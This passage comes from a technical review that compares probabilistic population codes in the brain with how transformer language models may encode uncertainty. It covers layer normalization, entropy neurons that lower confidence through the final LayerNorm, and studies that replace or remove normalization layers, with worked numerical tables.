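Average firing also follows uncertainty in brain areas closer to motor output. In *Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex*, changes in firing correlated with the monkeys' uncertainty about where to reach, and less well with how much weight they gave to the visual cue. This relates firing rates to uncertainty but does not establish that the rates are proportional to precision.

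### Average and variability can both be right

The main alternative to the linear PPC is the theory that neural activity consists of samples from the posterior. In *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016) use this theory to predict that variability directly encodes perceptual uncertainty and average activity does not. The drop in variability that Festa and colleagues found for larger images fits this prediction.

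The two theories may concern different unknowns. Shivkumar, Lange and colleagues, in *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples*, assume that V1 neurons sample the intensities of many small image features. An experimenter usually asks about something else, such as the orientation $s$ of a grating. They show that, with many samples, the posterior over orientation is

$$p(s \mid \text{samples}) \propto g(s)\,\exp\big(\mathbf h(s)\cdot\bar{\mathbf x}\big)$$

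where $\bar{\mathbf x}$ is the vector of average responses. This is a linear PPC. If $g(s)$ is flat, doubling all the average responses doubles every difference in log probability between orientations, so gain again means certainty. The variability of the same neurons reflects uncertainty about the feature intensities. An experiment that sets gain against variability therefore has to specify which unknown it is about.

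The reconciliation makes the code harder to read because the weights $\mathbf h(s)$ depend on the set of images in the task. For instance, a brain area that needs the orientation would have to learn new weights for gratings of a different size.

### The same vector and its double

In these codes, the overall scale of the activity represents certainty. The table shows how each kind of division affects that scale, using the vector (4, 3, 1) and its double. The first row uses the form of division that a linear PPC needs for a change of coordinates, with products of activities in the numerator and an unsquared sum in the denominator.

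| Operation | Output for (4, 3, 1) | Output for (8, 6, 2) | Effect on the factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-code division, $x_i^2/\sum_j x_j$ | 2, 1.125, 0.125 | 4, 2.25, 0.25 | Keeps it |
| LayerNorm | 1.07, 0.27, −1.34 | 1.07, 0.27, −1.34 | Deletes it |
| Softmax | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.002 | Turns it into sharpness |
| LayerNorm, then softmax | 0.65, 0.29, 0.06 | 0.65, 0.29, 0.06 | Deletes it |

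A linear PPC needs a softmax as its last step to turn weighted sums of spike counts into probabilities. Doubling the spike counts then makes the posterior sharper, as it should.

A transformer also ends with a weighted sum and a softmax, but it normalizes first. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write the next-token distribution as

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h)\big)$$

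where $h$ is the final state of the residual stream and the matrix $W_U$ turns it into logits. This is the last row of the table. If a network stored its certainty in the overall length of $h$, the certainty could not reach the output.

### What a normalized readout loses

Losing the overall activity level doesn't affect a point estimate. In a linear PPC the posterior mean is $\mathbf b\cdot\mathbf r/\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf r$, so a common factor in the spike counts $\mathbf r$ cancels. Ignoring gain when reading out the mean is correct, because making an object brighter doesn't change its position.

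The precision is $\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf r$, so it scales with the firing rates. Suppose a population encodes a position of 10 degrees with precision 4, and a sound indicates 20 degrees, also with precision 4. The combined estimate should be 15 degrees. If all the population's firing rates double, its precision becomes 8 and the combined estimate should be 13.3 degrees. A readout that first normalizes the population's activity gets the same vector in both cases, so it gives the same estimate, which must be wrong in at least one of them.

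In most current transformers, however, layer normalization leaves the length of the residual stream itself unchanged, and each addition changes the direction of a longer stream less. Precision has the same effect in Bayes' rule, where new evidence moves a confident estimate less than an uncertain one.

Adding to the stream can even match Bayes' rule exactly. Suppose two features of the stream hold a precision and the precision times the mean. The states (4, 40) and (1, 10) both have a mean of 10 degrees and look identical after RMSNorm. If a later layer adds (1, 5), which is evidence for 5 degrees with precision 1, the first state becomes (5, 45) and the second becomes (2, 15). Their means are now 9 and 7.5, as Bayes' rule requires. The addition weights the evidence correctly even though the layer that supplied it had no access to the state's length.

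But the final normalization removes the accumulated precision, so such a network could output the right position without indicating its certainty. Intermediate layers could not use the precision either, for example to control whether the network gathers more evidence. In the original transformer, which normalized the residual stream itself after every addition, the correct weighting of evidence would also be lost.

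### Certainty in a direction

Normalization removes very little information. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the outputs of LayerNorm and RMSNorm always lie on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on learned parameters. For a vector with 4,096 features, RMSNorm discards one number and LayerNorm discards two. A network can preserve its certainty by storing it in any of the remaining numbers.

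LayerNorm removes a scaling factor only if the whole vector shares it, so one way to preserve information about gain is to include a feature that does not grow with the rest. Appending a constant 5 to the vector from the table gives (4, 3, 1, 5), and doubling only the first three features gives (8, 6, 2, 5). RMSNorm turns these into (1.12, 0.84, 0.28, 1.40) and (1.41, 1.06, 0.35, 0.88). The first three features now grow with gain but level off. The constant feature adds $5^2$ to the sum of squares in the denominator, where it acts like $\sigma^n$ in the standard formula for divisive normalization.

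Normalization would also preserve the sparse code that Orhan and Ma found in their networks' hidden layers, because rescaling a vector does not change how many of its features are active. A network can also store the posterior along several directions, as in the language models that Balcells and colleagues probed. In most settings they tested, when the sequences were long enough, the activations held more information about the full process than they did for sequences that preserved only the dependence between neighbouring tokens.

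The query matrix could turn a certainty feature encoded in a vector's direction back into length, producing a longer query and so sharper attention. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, note that many recent models prevent this by normalizing queries and keys. The small constant in RMSNorm's denominator preserves only a trace of the input vector's length, because the output's sensitivity to that length falls roughly as its inverse cube.

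Tao and colleagues tested whether models use key lengths by shuffling them between texts without changing the keys' directions. The loss rose by 0.188 in a standard model with 190 million parameters, and by 0.00012 in one with normalized queries and keys. The standard model therefore relies on key lengths, but these determine how much attention a token attracts, so the result does not show that they encode certainty.

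Losing the lengths seems to have little effect on performance. At 7 billion parameters, validation loss was 2.89 for the standard model and 2.90 with normalization. Tao and colleagues also built a version that converts size into direction before forming queries and keys. It passes weighted sums of the input through sines and cosines, so an input of 1 might become (0.54, 0.84) and an input of 2 might become (−0.42, 0.91), both of length 1. This version had the lowest loss, 2.86, though the extra nonlinearity may account for part of the improvement.

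### Vector length and uncertainty in language models

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, found that longer residual stream vectors went with less certain predictions in trained language models, the opposite of what a gain code would produce. In the last quarter of the layers, vector length correlated positively with the entropy of the next-token distribution. The rank correlations were between 0.63 and 0.67 in three Qwen3 models and 0.52 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

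They suggest that tokens critical to the reasoning need sharper differences between logits and therefore longer vectors. But sharper differences mean lower entropy, so this explanation predicts a negative correlation between vector length and entropy. The final normalization would also remove the extra length before the network computes the logits.

Zhang and colleagues also shortened unusually long vectors in the late layers to a tenth of their length. Performance on reasoning problems fell much more than when they shortened the vectors of randomly chosen tokens in the same way, so the later layers evidently depend on the long vectors. But this doesn't show that length measures uncertainty, because shortening a vector tenfold also gives everything later layers add to it ten times as much relative weight.

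Position can distort any such correlation. The first token is often an attention sink with a very long vector, and it is also where the model has the least context for a prediction. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* reports that at one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the first token's vector was 11 times as long as normal. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance of the activations in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. When they left out the first position, that share fell to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B it remained at 99.7%, so leaving out one token isn't always enough.

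Token frequency is a second confound. *The Tell-Tale Norm* reports long vectors at words such as "if" and "but", which are common and can precede many different continuations. At the input, however, rare tokens tend to have longer vectors. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and the variance of its embedding's features. After LayerNorm makes the lengths nearly equal, the frequency could still be recovered from the vector's direction.

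Lengths also have no common scale across models. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) reports average lengths from 13 in a small Llama model to 6,420 in a small Gemma model and treats length as a measure of "representational energy rather than confidence".

In most tests that compare the two, a vector's direction is more informative than its length. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the average length was 1,665 (standard deviation 312) when a small Qwen3 model answered correctly and 1,627 (standard deviation 184) when it answered wrongly, a difference of only about 0.15 standard deviations. Direction was more informative. On a scale where 1 means perfect alignment, vectors for questions the model declined to answer had an average alignment of 0.36 with one particular direction, compared with 0.10 for wrong answers.

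Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes on seven models to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only the activation vector's length performed near chance, while probes given only its direction did about as well as probes given both. None of these concepts is uncertainty, though truthfulness is related to it. Lengths also varied least after the last layer, so a gain code could carry little information just before the output.

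Length still affected how well the models wrote. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned the vectors strongly towards a concept, making them 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed the strength of the concept in the text. They suggest that the extra length leaves room for other information the model needs. But later layers also have more difficulty turning a longer vector, so the effect could occur even if length represented nothing.

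Several studies find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to confidence or correctness. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) obtains one by averaging the difference between activations over fifty labelled examples, then scores each new answer by its dot product with that direction. Such a direction might partly reflect which questions are easy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by comparing activations for high and low stated confidence within the same question, so difficulty, topic and wording cannot explain the difference. It then adds the direction to the activations of models from three families to test whether this changes their stated confidence.

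Stated confidence, correctness and next-token entropy are different quantities, and none of them is the width of a known posterior. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) notes that token entropy mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts, and that models can be confidently wrong about common misconceptions. The within-question comparison is therefore good evidence for a direction tied to stated confidence, but the positive correlation between length and entropy still needs to be tested with both token frequency and position held fixed.

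### Evidence that would show a gain code

A synthetic task could provide such a test. Each sequence would give several noisy readings of a position, each labeled with its precision, and end with the same query token in the same place. The query token's frequency and its position in the sequence would then be constant, while the exact posterior precision varied from sequence to sequence.

In a gain code, some group of features should grow in proportion to the exact precision, while the ratios between them depend only on the posterior mean. Each independent reading should add to these features, as spikes add in cue combination. A correlation between precision and the length of the whole vector would be much weaker evidence of a gain code, since that length also depends on everything else in the stream.

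The decisive test would be to double this group of features and leave the rest of the stream alone. If the readings so far imply 10 degrees with precision 4, doubling the group should leave the predicted position at 10 and halve the predicted variance from 0.25 to 0.125. If a further reading then indicates 20 degrees with precision 4, the new estimate should be 13.3 degrees instead of 15. If the network instead stores certainty in a separate feature, changing that feature alone should have these effects, and doubling the position features should not.

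Doubling the entire stream just before the final normalization could not reveal a gain code, because the output would stay the same whatever code the network uses. Doubling it earlier would reduce the relative effect of all later additions, including those unrelated to position. To separate this effect from a gain code, an experimenter could double only the chosen features, hold the later additions and normalization divisors at their original values, and check whether the predicted variance still changes.

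## Neurons that set confidence through the final layer normalization

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how a few neurons in the last feed-forward layer lower a language model's confidence through the final LayerNorm. Each neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream in a direction that the output matrix, which turns the stream into logits, maps to nearly zero. The vector has little direct effect on which tokens are favoured, but it lengthens the stream. LayerNorm divides by that length, so all the logits shrink together. Doubling the whole stream just before the normalization would not change the output, because the division would cancel the increase.

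Suppose the stream has length 10 and gives three tokens logits of 4, 2 and 0, and a neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to the stream, in an ignored direction. By Pythagoras' theorem the new length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 17.3^2} = 20$, so the division halves the logits. The table also shows the effect of shorter vectors.

| Length of added vector | Length of stream | Logits | Probabilities |
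|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 3.6, 1.8, 0 | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 2.8, 1.4, 0 | 0.77, 0.19, 0.05 |
| 17.3 | 20 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

A vector half as long as the stream hardly matters, because perpendicular lengths add as squares. A neuron therefore needs a very large output to work this way. (LayerNorm's learned bias adds a fixed amount to each logit after the division, so the logits shrink exactly in proportion only without that bias, as in RMSNorm.)

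### Large weights with no visible purpose

Katz and Belinkov noticed such neurons in 2023, and Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues named them entropy neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). Gurnee and colleagues expected neurons with large weights to be important, since weight decay penalizes large weights. One such neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium puzzled them because its direct effect on the logits varied less across tokens than any other neuron's in the model. When they set its activation high, LayerNorm's divisor and the entropy of the prediction both rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed.

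They also found a neuron that writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers entropy. They point out that forcing an activation doesn't show that the network uses the neuron this way on ordinary text. In some cases, a higher activation of the entropy neuron lowered the entropy. This can happen when the stream already points the other way along the ignored direction, because the neuron then reduces the stream's length.

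Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for the same combination of large weights and little direct effect. For a neuron with output vector $w$, they computed

$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \text{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where $u_t$ is the output matrix's row for token $t$ and the variance is over the whole vocabulary. A neuron that changes every logit by about the same amount has a low LogitVar and little direct influence, since softmax ignores a shared constant. Six neurons stood out.

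To see where these neurons write, the researchers split the 768-dimensional stream into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the output matrix responds to them. The response drops to nearly zero at around the 755th direction. All six neurons write almost exclusively to the remaining dozen or so directions, where even a long vector barely changes the logits.

### Holding the divisor fixed

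Stolfo and colleagues then tested whether the effect works through LayerNorm. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average (mean ablation) and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text, which is the neuron's total effect. They repeated the ablation with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for the six entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller, in some cases a small fraction of the total.

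About 80% of the neurons' effect went through LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30–40% did in Gemma 2B and two Pythia models. Dropout, which randomly sets features to zero during training, may explain part of the difference. Of two Pythia models that differed only in dropout, the one trained with dropout had an output matrix that responded less to its weakest directions.

Later studies support different parts of this account. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) ablated three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. The loss rose, but the same ablations had no effect in a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) ablated 30 entropy neurons in each of three language models as they answered questions about a passage. Entropy fell consistently, while ablating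 50 random neurons from the same layer changed almost nothing. The study selected neurons by LogitVar alone and let the divisor vary, so it replicated the effect on entropy but did not test the mechanism.

### Hedging on repeated text

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, number 2378, slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. The first table shows why training could favour this. Halving the logits raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 nats if the top token is correct, and lowers it from 4.14 to 2.41 if the third token is. If only these two outcomes were possible, halving the logits would lower the average loss when the third token was correct more than about 13% of the time.

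Stolfo and colleagues studied the neuron on 100-token passages, each repeated so that the second half of the text was almost fully predictable. Transformers exploit such repetition with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Four of the six entropy neurons changed their activity substantially in the second half. When the researchers capped neuron 2378 at its first-half average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. In natural text with repeated six-token phrases, it fell by up to 20%.

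Induction heads help activate the neuron. When Stolfo and colleagues switched off the strongest one by making it attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activity fell from about 9 to about 4. Switching off comparable heads that do not perform induction had little effect.

### Setting a temperature

Dividing all logits by a number $T$ before the softmax is called temperature scaling. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a way to correct a finished model's confidence, with a single $T$ for all inputs. Entropy neurons can set a different $T$ for every token, equal to the factor by which they lengthen the stream. In terms of probabilities, the operation is

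$$p_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

This differs from marginalization, which would average several distributions. Suppose "Mr. Smith" appears in a text and "Mr." appears again later. The next table gives invented probabilities for the word after the second "Mr.", depending on whether the text is repeating itself or starting something new.

| Distribution | Smith | Brown | Jones |
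|---|---|---|---|
| If the text is repeating | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| If it is starting something new | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Equal average of both (marginalization) | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| First row with $T = 2$ | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Both methods give Smith a probability of 0.67, but only marginalization correctly ranks Jones as the more likely alternative, because a temperature cannot change the order of the tokens.

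With only two options, the right temperature can reproduce the result of marginalizing. After three matching readings in the sensor task, $T = 3.4$ changes the plug-in estimate from 0.999 to the exact answer, 0.87. But another part of the network would have to compute that value of $T$. After the readings 1, 1, 0, no temperature works, because the plug-in estimate is 0.50 at every temperature, while the exact answer is 0.61.

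High temperatures also move a prediction towards equal probabilities for all tokens. An observer who distrusts the context should instead return to the prior, in which common words are more probable than rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues also found token-frequency neurons, which move the prediction towards or away from the overall frequency distribution by raising or lowering each logit in proportion to the log of the token's frequency.

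A higher temperature always makes a single prediction more uncertain, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that applying the same higher temperature at each step can reduce the entropy of the complete sequence. For example, the higher temperature may raise the probability of a first token after which only one continuation is likely.

In some models, entropy neurons do more than act as a temperature. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 answered "English", but it answered "Japanese" after they ablated 12 entropy neurons. Such switches were rare. Of the answers that had matched neither the model's knowledge nor the context, 2.5% changed to copying the context, compared with 0.3% when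 they ablated random neurons. In Llama-3-8B, ablating entropy neurons changed 6.2%. The models always chose the most probable token, so a change of temperature alone could not have altered any answer. The entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B also had smaller output weights than other neurons, unlike those in GPT-2.

### Longer vectors and less certainty

Higher gain means more certainty in a linear PPC, but with entropy neurons, a longer residual stream vector means a less certain prediction. Layer normalization's division would remove the certainty encoded in a PPC's gain, whereas in models such as GPT-2 Small, most of an entropy neuron's effect on the output depends on that division.

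The reversed sign applies only to length in the ignored directions. Let $r$ be the part of the stream that the output matrix reads and $u$ the part that it ignores. With RMSNorm, the logits are then proportional to

$$\frac{W_U\,r}{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2}}$$

If $u$ has length 17.3, doubling $r$ from length 10 to length 20 raises the top token's probability from 0.67 to 0.79, much as higher gain would. The ignored part, $u$, plays the role of the constant $\sigma$ in divisive normalization, but the network can set it separately for each token. An entropy neuron therefore resembles a member of a normalization pool more than a neuron in a population code. It favours no token but weakens the preferences among them, much as some image patterns suppress a visual neuron without exciting it.

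These neurons would also produce a positive correlation between the stream's length and the entropy of the prediction, like the one *The Tell-Tale Norm* reports. They cannot fully explain the reported correlation, because it appears throughout the last quarter of the layers and almost all the neurons studied here are in the final layer.

### Do the neurons track a posterior?

On repeated text, the relevant posterior is the probability that the repetition will continue. It should rise as more tokens match, so hedging should weaken. Neuron 2870 in GPT-2 Small fits this pattern because it fires strongly only on the first few repeated tokens. But most of the others, including neuron 2378, become more active as the repetition goes on. They may be correcting for growing overconfidence elsewhere in the network rather than representing the posterior.

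The signal from the induction heads also seems too general to carry a posterior over the next token. Stolfo and colleagues replaced the output of the strongest head with its average over repeated passages, which removed everything specific to the current token. The activity of neuron 2378 fell only from 9 to about 8, so it apparently responds mainly to the fact that the text is repeating. They regard this evidence as preliminary.

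Kuleshova and colleagues found a similar conflict in question answering. Ablating induction heads made correct answers less probable and raised entropy, so these heads increase confidence overall. But it also reduced the activity of the entropy neurons, so the heads excite neurons that lower confidence. As a result, correct answers taken from the passage may look uncertain. In one group of answers from a Qwen model, predictions based on entropy marked the answers as wrong while predictions based on induction head activity marked them as correct, and the entropy-based predictions were right only 8.1% of the time. The researchers attribute this to entropy neurons, but they did not check whether ablating those neurons stops correct answers from being marked as wrong.

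The overall harm may be small, at least for short answers. Kuleshova and colleagues adjusted the average entropy for induction-head activity and used the result to detect wrong answers in conversations about a passage. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the adjustment changed the score from 0.79 to 0.80 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.83 to 0.82 for Mistral-7B.

Calibration does not show that a model's confidence tracks a posterior either. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that next-token training should often produce calibrated models, and that later reinforcement learning can make them less calibrated. But a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is also calibrated, despite ignoring all the evidence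 about any particular day.

Entropy neurons are probably only one influence on confidence. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after post-training, the additional training that turns them into assistants and changes how confident they are. In three model families, 8 to 10 of the top 10 entropy neurons stayed the same, with similar weights. Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons do not explain the change in confidence. However, they compared only weights, and the same neurons could fire more or less strongly after post-training.

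None of these studies compared the neurons' activity with an exact posterior, but the sensor task would allow that comparison. If a network computed the plug-in estimate and corrected it with entropy neurons, those neurons would have to increase the residual stream's norm by a factor of 3.1 after two matching readings, 3.4 after three and 3.6 after four.

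## Transformers without normalization layers

If layer normalization performs a probabilistic computation that a model needs, a model without it should make specific errors. If the division removes an irrelevant shared scale, the model should make errors when the scale of its input changes. If the division lets entropy neurons lower confidence, the model should rank tokens in much the same order but give the top token too much probability. In the small networks of Mohammadpour and Franke, a second piece of evidence that agrees with the first should add too little. A general decline in performance would be much weaker evidence, because removing almost any part of a trained network makes it perform somewhat worse.

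Researchers have either trained transformers from scratch with a replacement for LayerNorm or removed LayerNorm from models that were already trained.

### Replacing the division with a curve

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced every normalization layer with a function they call Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

$$y_i = g_i \tanh(\alpha x_i) + b_i$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Each layer has a single learned number $\alpha$, and $g_i$ and $b_i$ are the same learned gains and biases as in LayerNorm.

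The idea came from plotting LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs in trained networks. The points for each token lie on a straight line, since LayerNorm divides all the token's features by the same number. Tokens with extreme values have larger standard deviations and therefore flatter lines. In the deeper layers, the lines of many tokens together form an S, with about 99% of the points in its nearly straight middle part.

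DyT reproduces this S-shape without the pooling that produced it. *LENS* (2026), a proposal to replace both LayerNorm and softmax, describes LayerNorm and its substitutes as multiplying each feature by a factor and then shifting it. In RMSNorm without learned gains, the factor is one over the root mean square of all the features. In DyT, the factor for feature $i$ is $\tanh(\alpha x_i)/x_i$, which depends on no other feature. Divisive normalization requires a factor that depends on other features, so no element-wise function can implement it. The table compares RMSNorm and DyT for three inputs, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and no learned gains.

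| Input | RMSNorm | DyT |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 | 1.36, 1.02, 0.34 | 0.96, 0.91, 0.46 |
| 40, 3, 1 | 1.73, 0.13, 0.04 | 1.00, 0.91, 0.46 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 1.36, 1.02, 0.34 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.76 |

In the second row, the first feature is ten times as large. RMSNorm reduces the other two, much as a normalization pool suppresses a visual neuron, while their DyT outputs stay the same. The third row shows that DyT is not scale-invariant either. Zhu and colleagues compare DyT's squashing to how biological neurons saturate under strong input, though saturation does not require a pool.

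DyT adapts to the typical size of its inputs. During training, $\alpha$ stayed close to one over the standard deviation of the layer's activations. But every token gets the same $\alpha$, so it cannot be an estimate of an individual token's scale.

A network that replaces its normalization layers with DyT could still pool across features elsewhere. The next layer mixes features, and the network could approximate a pooled quantity there, as the ReLU networks of Orhan and Ma approximate a quotient. DyT also preserves some information about a vector's length, so a gain code could in principle reach the output.

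### Equal scores on many tasks

In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for a function that works better than tanh. The best they found, which they call Derf, is the error function, a rescaled version of the cumulative Gaussian distribution, with a learned shift added to its input. The table combines results from both studies.

| Model | Measure | Normalization | DyT | Derf |
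|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Large | Accuracy on images | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| Diffusion transformer, XL | Distance from real images (lower is better) | 19.9 | 20.8 | 18.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Validation loss on speech | 1.92 | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| HyenaDNA | Accuracy on DNA sequences | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Validation loss on text | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
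| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | Training loss on text | 1.59 | 1.60 | not tested |
| LLaMA, 70 billion parameters | Training loss on text | 1.45 | 1.45 | not tested |

The strongest evidence that DyT works in language models comes from LLaMA. Zhu and colleagues trained four sizes on 200 billion tokens each, and at every size the DyT and RMSNorm versions had the same average score on 15 benchmarks to three decimal places. For the DyT versions, they had to tune the starting value of $\alpha$, with smaller values for larger models, and they added a learned multiplier after the embedding.

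Chen and colleagues tested different curves in place of LayerNorm in a vision transformer. The curve had to be roughly centred on zero, responsive to small inputs and slow to grow for large ones. It worked best if it was also bounded and never changed direction. The model failed to train with a straight line, but with a line cut off at −1 and 1 it reached 82.3%, the same score as with LayerNorm. All these conditions concern how one feature's output depends on its own input.

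Normalization still gave the lowest training loss in all ten models that Chen and colleagues measured. For GPT-2 the loss was 2.948, compared with 2.970 for Derf and 2.982 for DyT. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed curve fits the training data less closely and therefore overfits less. The per-token division may help a network fit its data, but the difference is small and doesn't show which computation is responsible.

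### Later trials

Results from 2026 are less favourable to DyT, especially in short runs.

| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss with normalization | Loss with DyT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | 64 million | 1 million | 9.38 | 6.82 |
| Verma | 64 million | 118 million | 3.63 | 4.31 |
| Abouzeid | 1 billion | 1 billion | 3.88 | 4.20 |
| Byun and colleagues | 374 million | 7.5 billion | 3.22 | 3.30 |
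| Byun and colleagues | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.88 | 2.89 |

In the first row, the models saw the same million tokens many times. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026) found that the normalized model had nearly memorized them, with a training loss of 0.12, while the DyT model's training loss was 2.47. About half of the DyT inputs were on the flat ends of the curve, which limits what the network can store. With 118 million tokens there was less to gain from this limit, and DyT was worse at every size up to 3.78 billion parameters. Heavy dropout gave a normalized model about the same loss as DyT there, which supports the idea that DyT restricts the network. All of Verma's runs used fewer than two tokens per parameter, while a common standard is about 20.

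Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, met that standard, and DyT was slightly worse than RMSNorm at both model sizes. They also tested a version that restores a pooled quantity by dividing each token's features by a multiple of that token's magnitude before applying tanh. At a billion parameters, this version reached a loss of 2.80, better than both DyT and RMSNorm. However, a method that keeps RMSNorm and shrinks its output in deeper layers also beat plain RMSNorm, with a loss of 2.85. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from limiting how much the residual stream grows with depth. Byun and colleagues trained each model only once.

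Two of six Llama-style DyT models that Verma trained never got past a plateau near their starting loss. Verma traced the failures to the feed-forward layers, which multiply two signals and so produce larger values. All three test runs converged when those layers used a different gate.

### Keeping training stable

Most of these failures concern training and have a good explanation that does not involve probabilities. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculated how much gradients grow from the last layer back to the first. Each block multiplies the squared gradient by one plus a term that depends on the average squared slope of the normalization step. The variance of the residual stream grows with depth. Under LayerNorm, the squared slope falls in inverse proportion to that variance. Under tanh, it falls more slowly,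 in inverse proportion to the square root of the variance, because fewer features lie on the steep part of the curve but that part stays equally steep.

If block $b$ multiplies the squared gradient by $1 + 0.5/b$ with LayerNorm and by $1 + 0.5/\sqrt{b}$ with tanh, the product over 100 blocks is about 11 with LayerNorm and about 6,000 with tanh. The constants are invented, but Alekseev derives this difference in growth, and measurements in 128-block vision transformers matched the theory reasonably well. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the growth, and models with a smaller $\alpha$ trained stably over a wider range of learning rates.

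Abouzeid (2026), in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, trained billion-parameter models with Derf and with RMSNorm under two optimizers, which helps to separate the effects of training from those of computation. After 1,000 steps, the Derf model was 0.31 nats worse than the RMSNorm model with the usual optimizer, AdamW, and 0.97 nats worse with a newer one, Muon. Muon made the weights grow about twice as fast, so in one late layer 83% of the values ended up on the flat ends of Derf's curve, compared with 10% under AdamW.

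Abouzeid then rescaled most of each layer's input using a running estimate of the size of the layer's activations, updated once per training step. This closed 84% of the gap. All tokens share the estimate, so it isn't an inference about any particular token's scale. In this case, then, most of Derf's shortfall came from not adjusting to growing weights.

The final normalization layer has a separate role in training, which is to keep the length of the last residual vector from affecting the loss. Once the correct token has the highest logit, multiplying all the logits by a number above one lowers the loss. For example, if the first token is correct, doubling logits of 4, 2 and 0 reduces the loss from 0.14 to 0.02 nats. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) shows that a network without a final normalization layer can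 get this reduction simply by lengthening its last residual vector. A network with the layer can still scale up the logits by increasing its output weights.

One study trained small models, with 1 to 30 million parameters, on simple stories while gradually replacing the division in their normalization layers with multiplication by a constant. When the final normalization layer kept its division, the loss rose by about 0.7–1.5%. When it did not, the logits grew rapidly unless an added penalty held the residual stream near a fixed size. A model without final normalization may therefore be overconfident because training pushes its logits to grow, even if LayerNorm never played a role in probabilistic inference.

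### Taking LayerNorm out of GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from trained GPT-2 models of all four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each token's standard deviation with a constant, the average over many tokens. The remaining steps of LayerNorm, subtracting the mean and applying the learned gains and biases, are linear.

Replacing all the divisors at once damaged the model irreparably, so the researchers replaced one at a time and fine-tuned for two to six steps after each. They started with the divisors for the inputs to the feed-forward layers, followed by those for the queries and keys, those for the values, and lastly the one in the final LayerNorm. The procedure took 300 steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest, with about half a million tokens of web text per step. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models for just as long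 with LayerNorm in place.

| GPT-2 model | Fine-tuning tokens | Original loss | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.16 billion | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 0.26 billion | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
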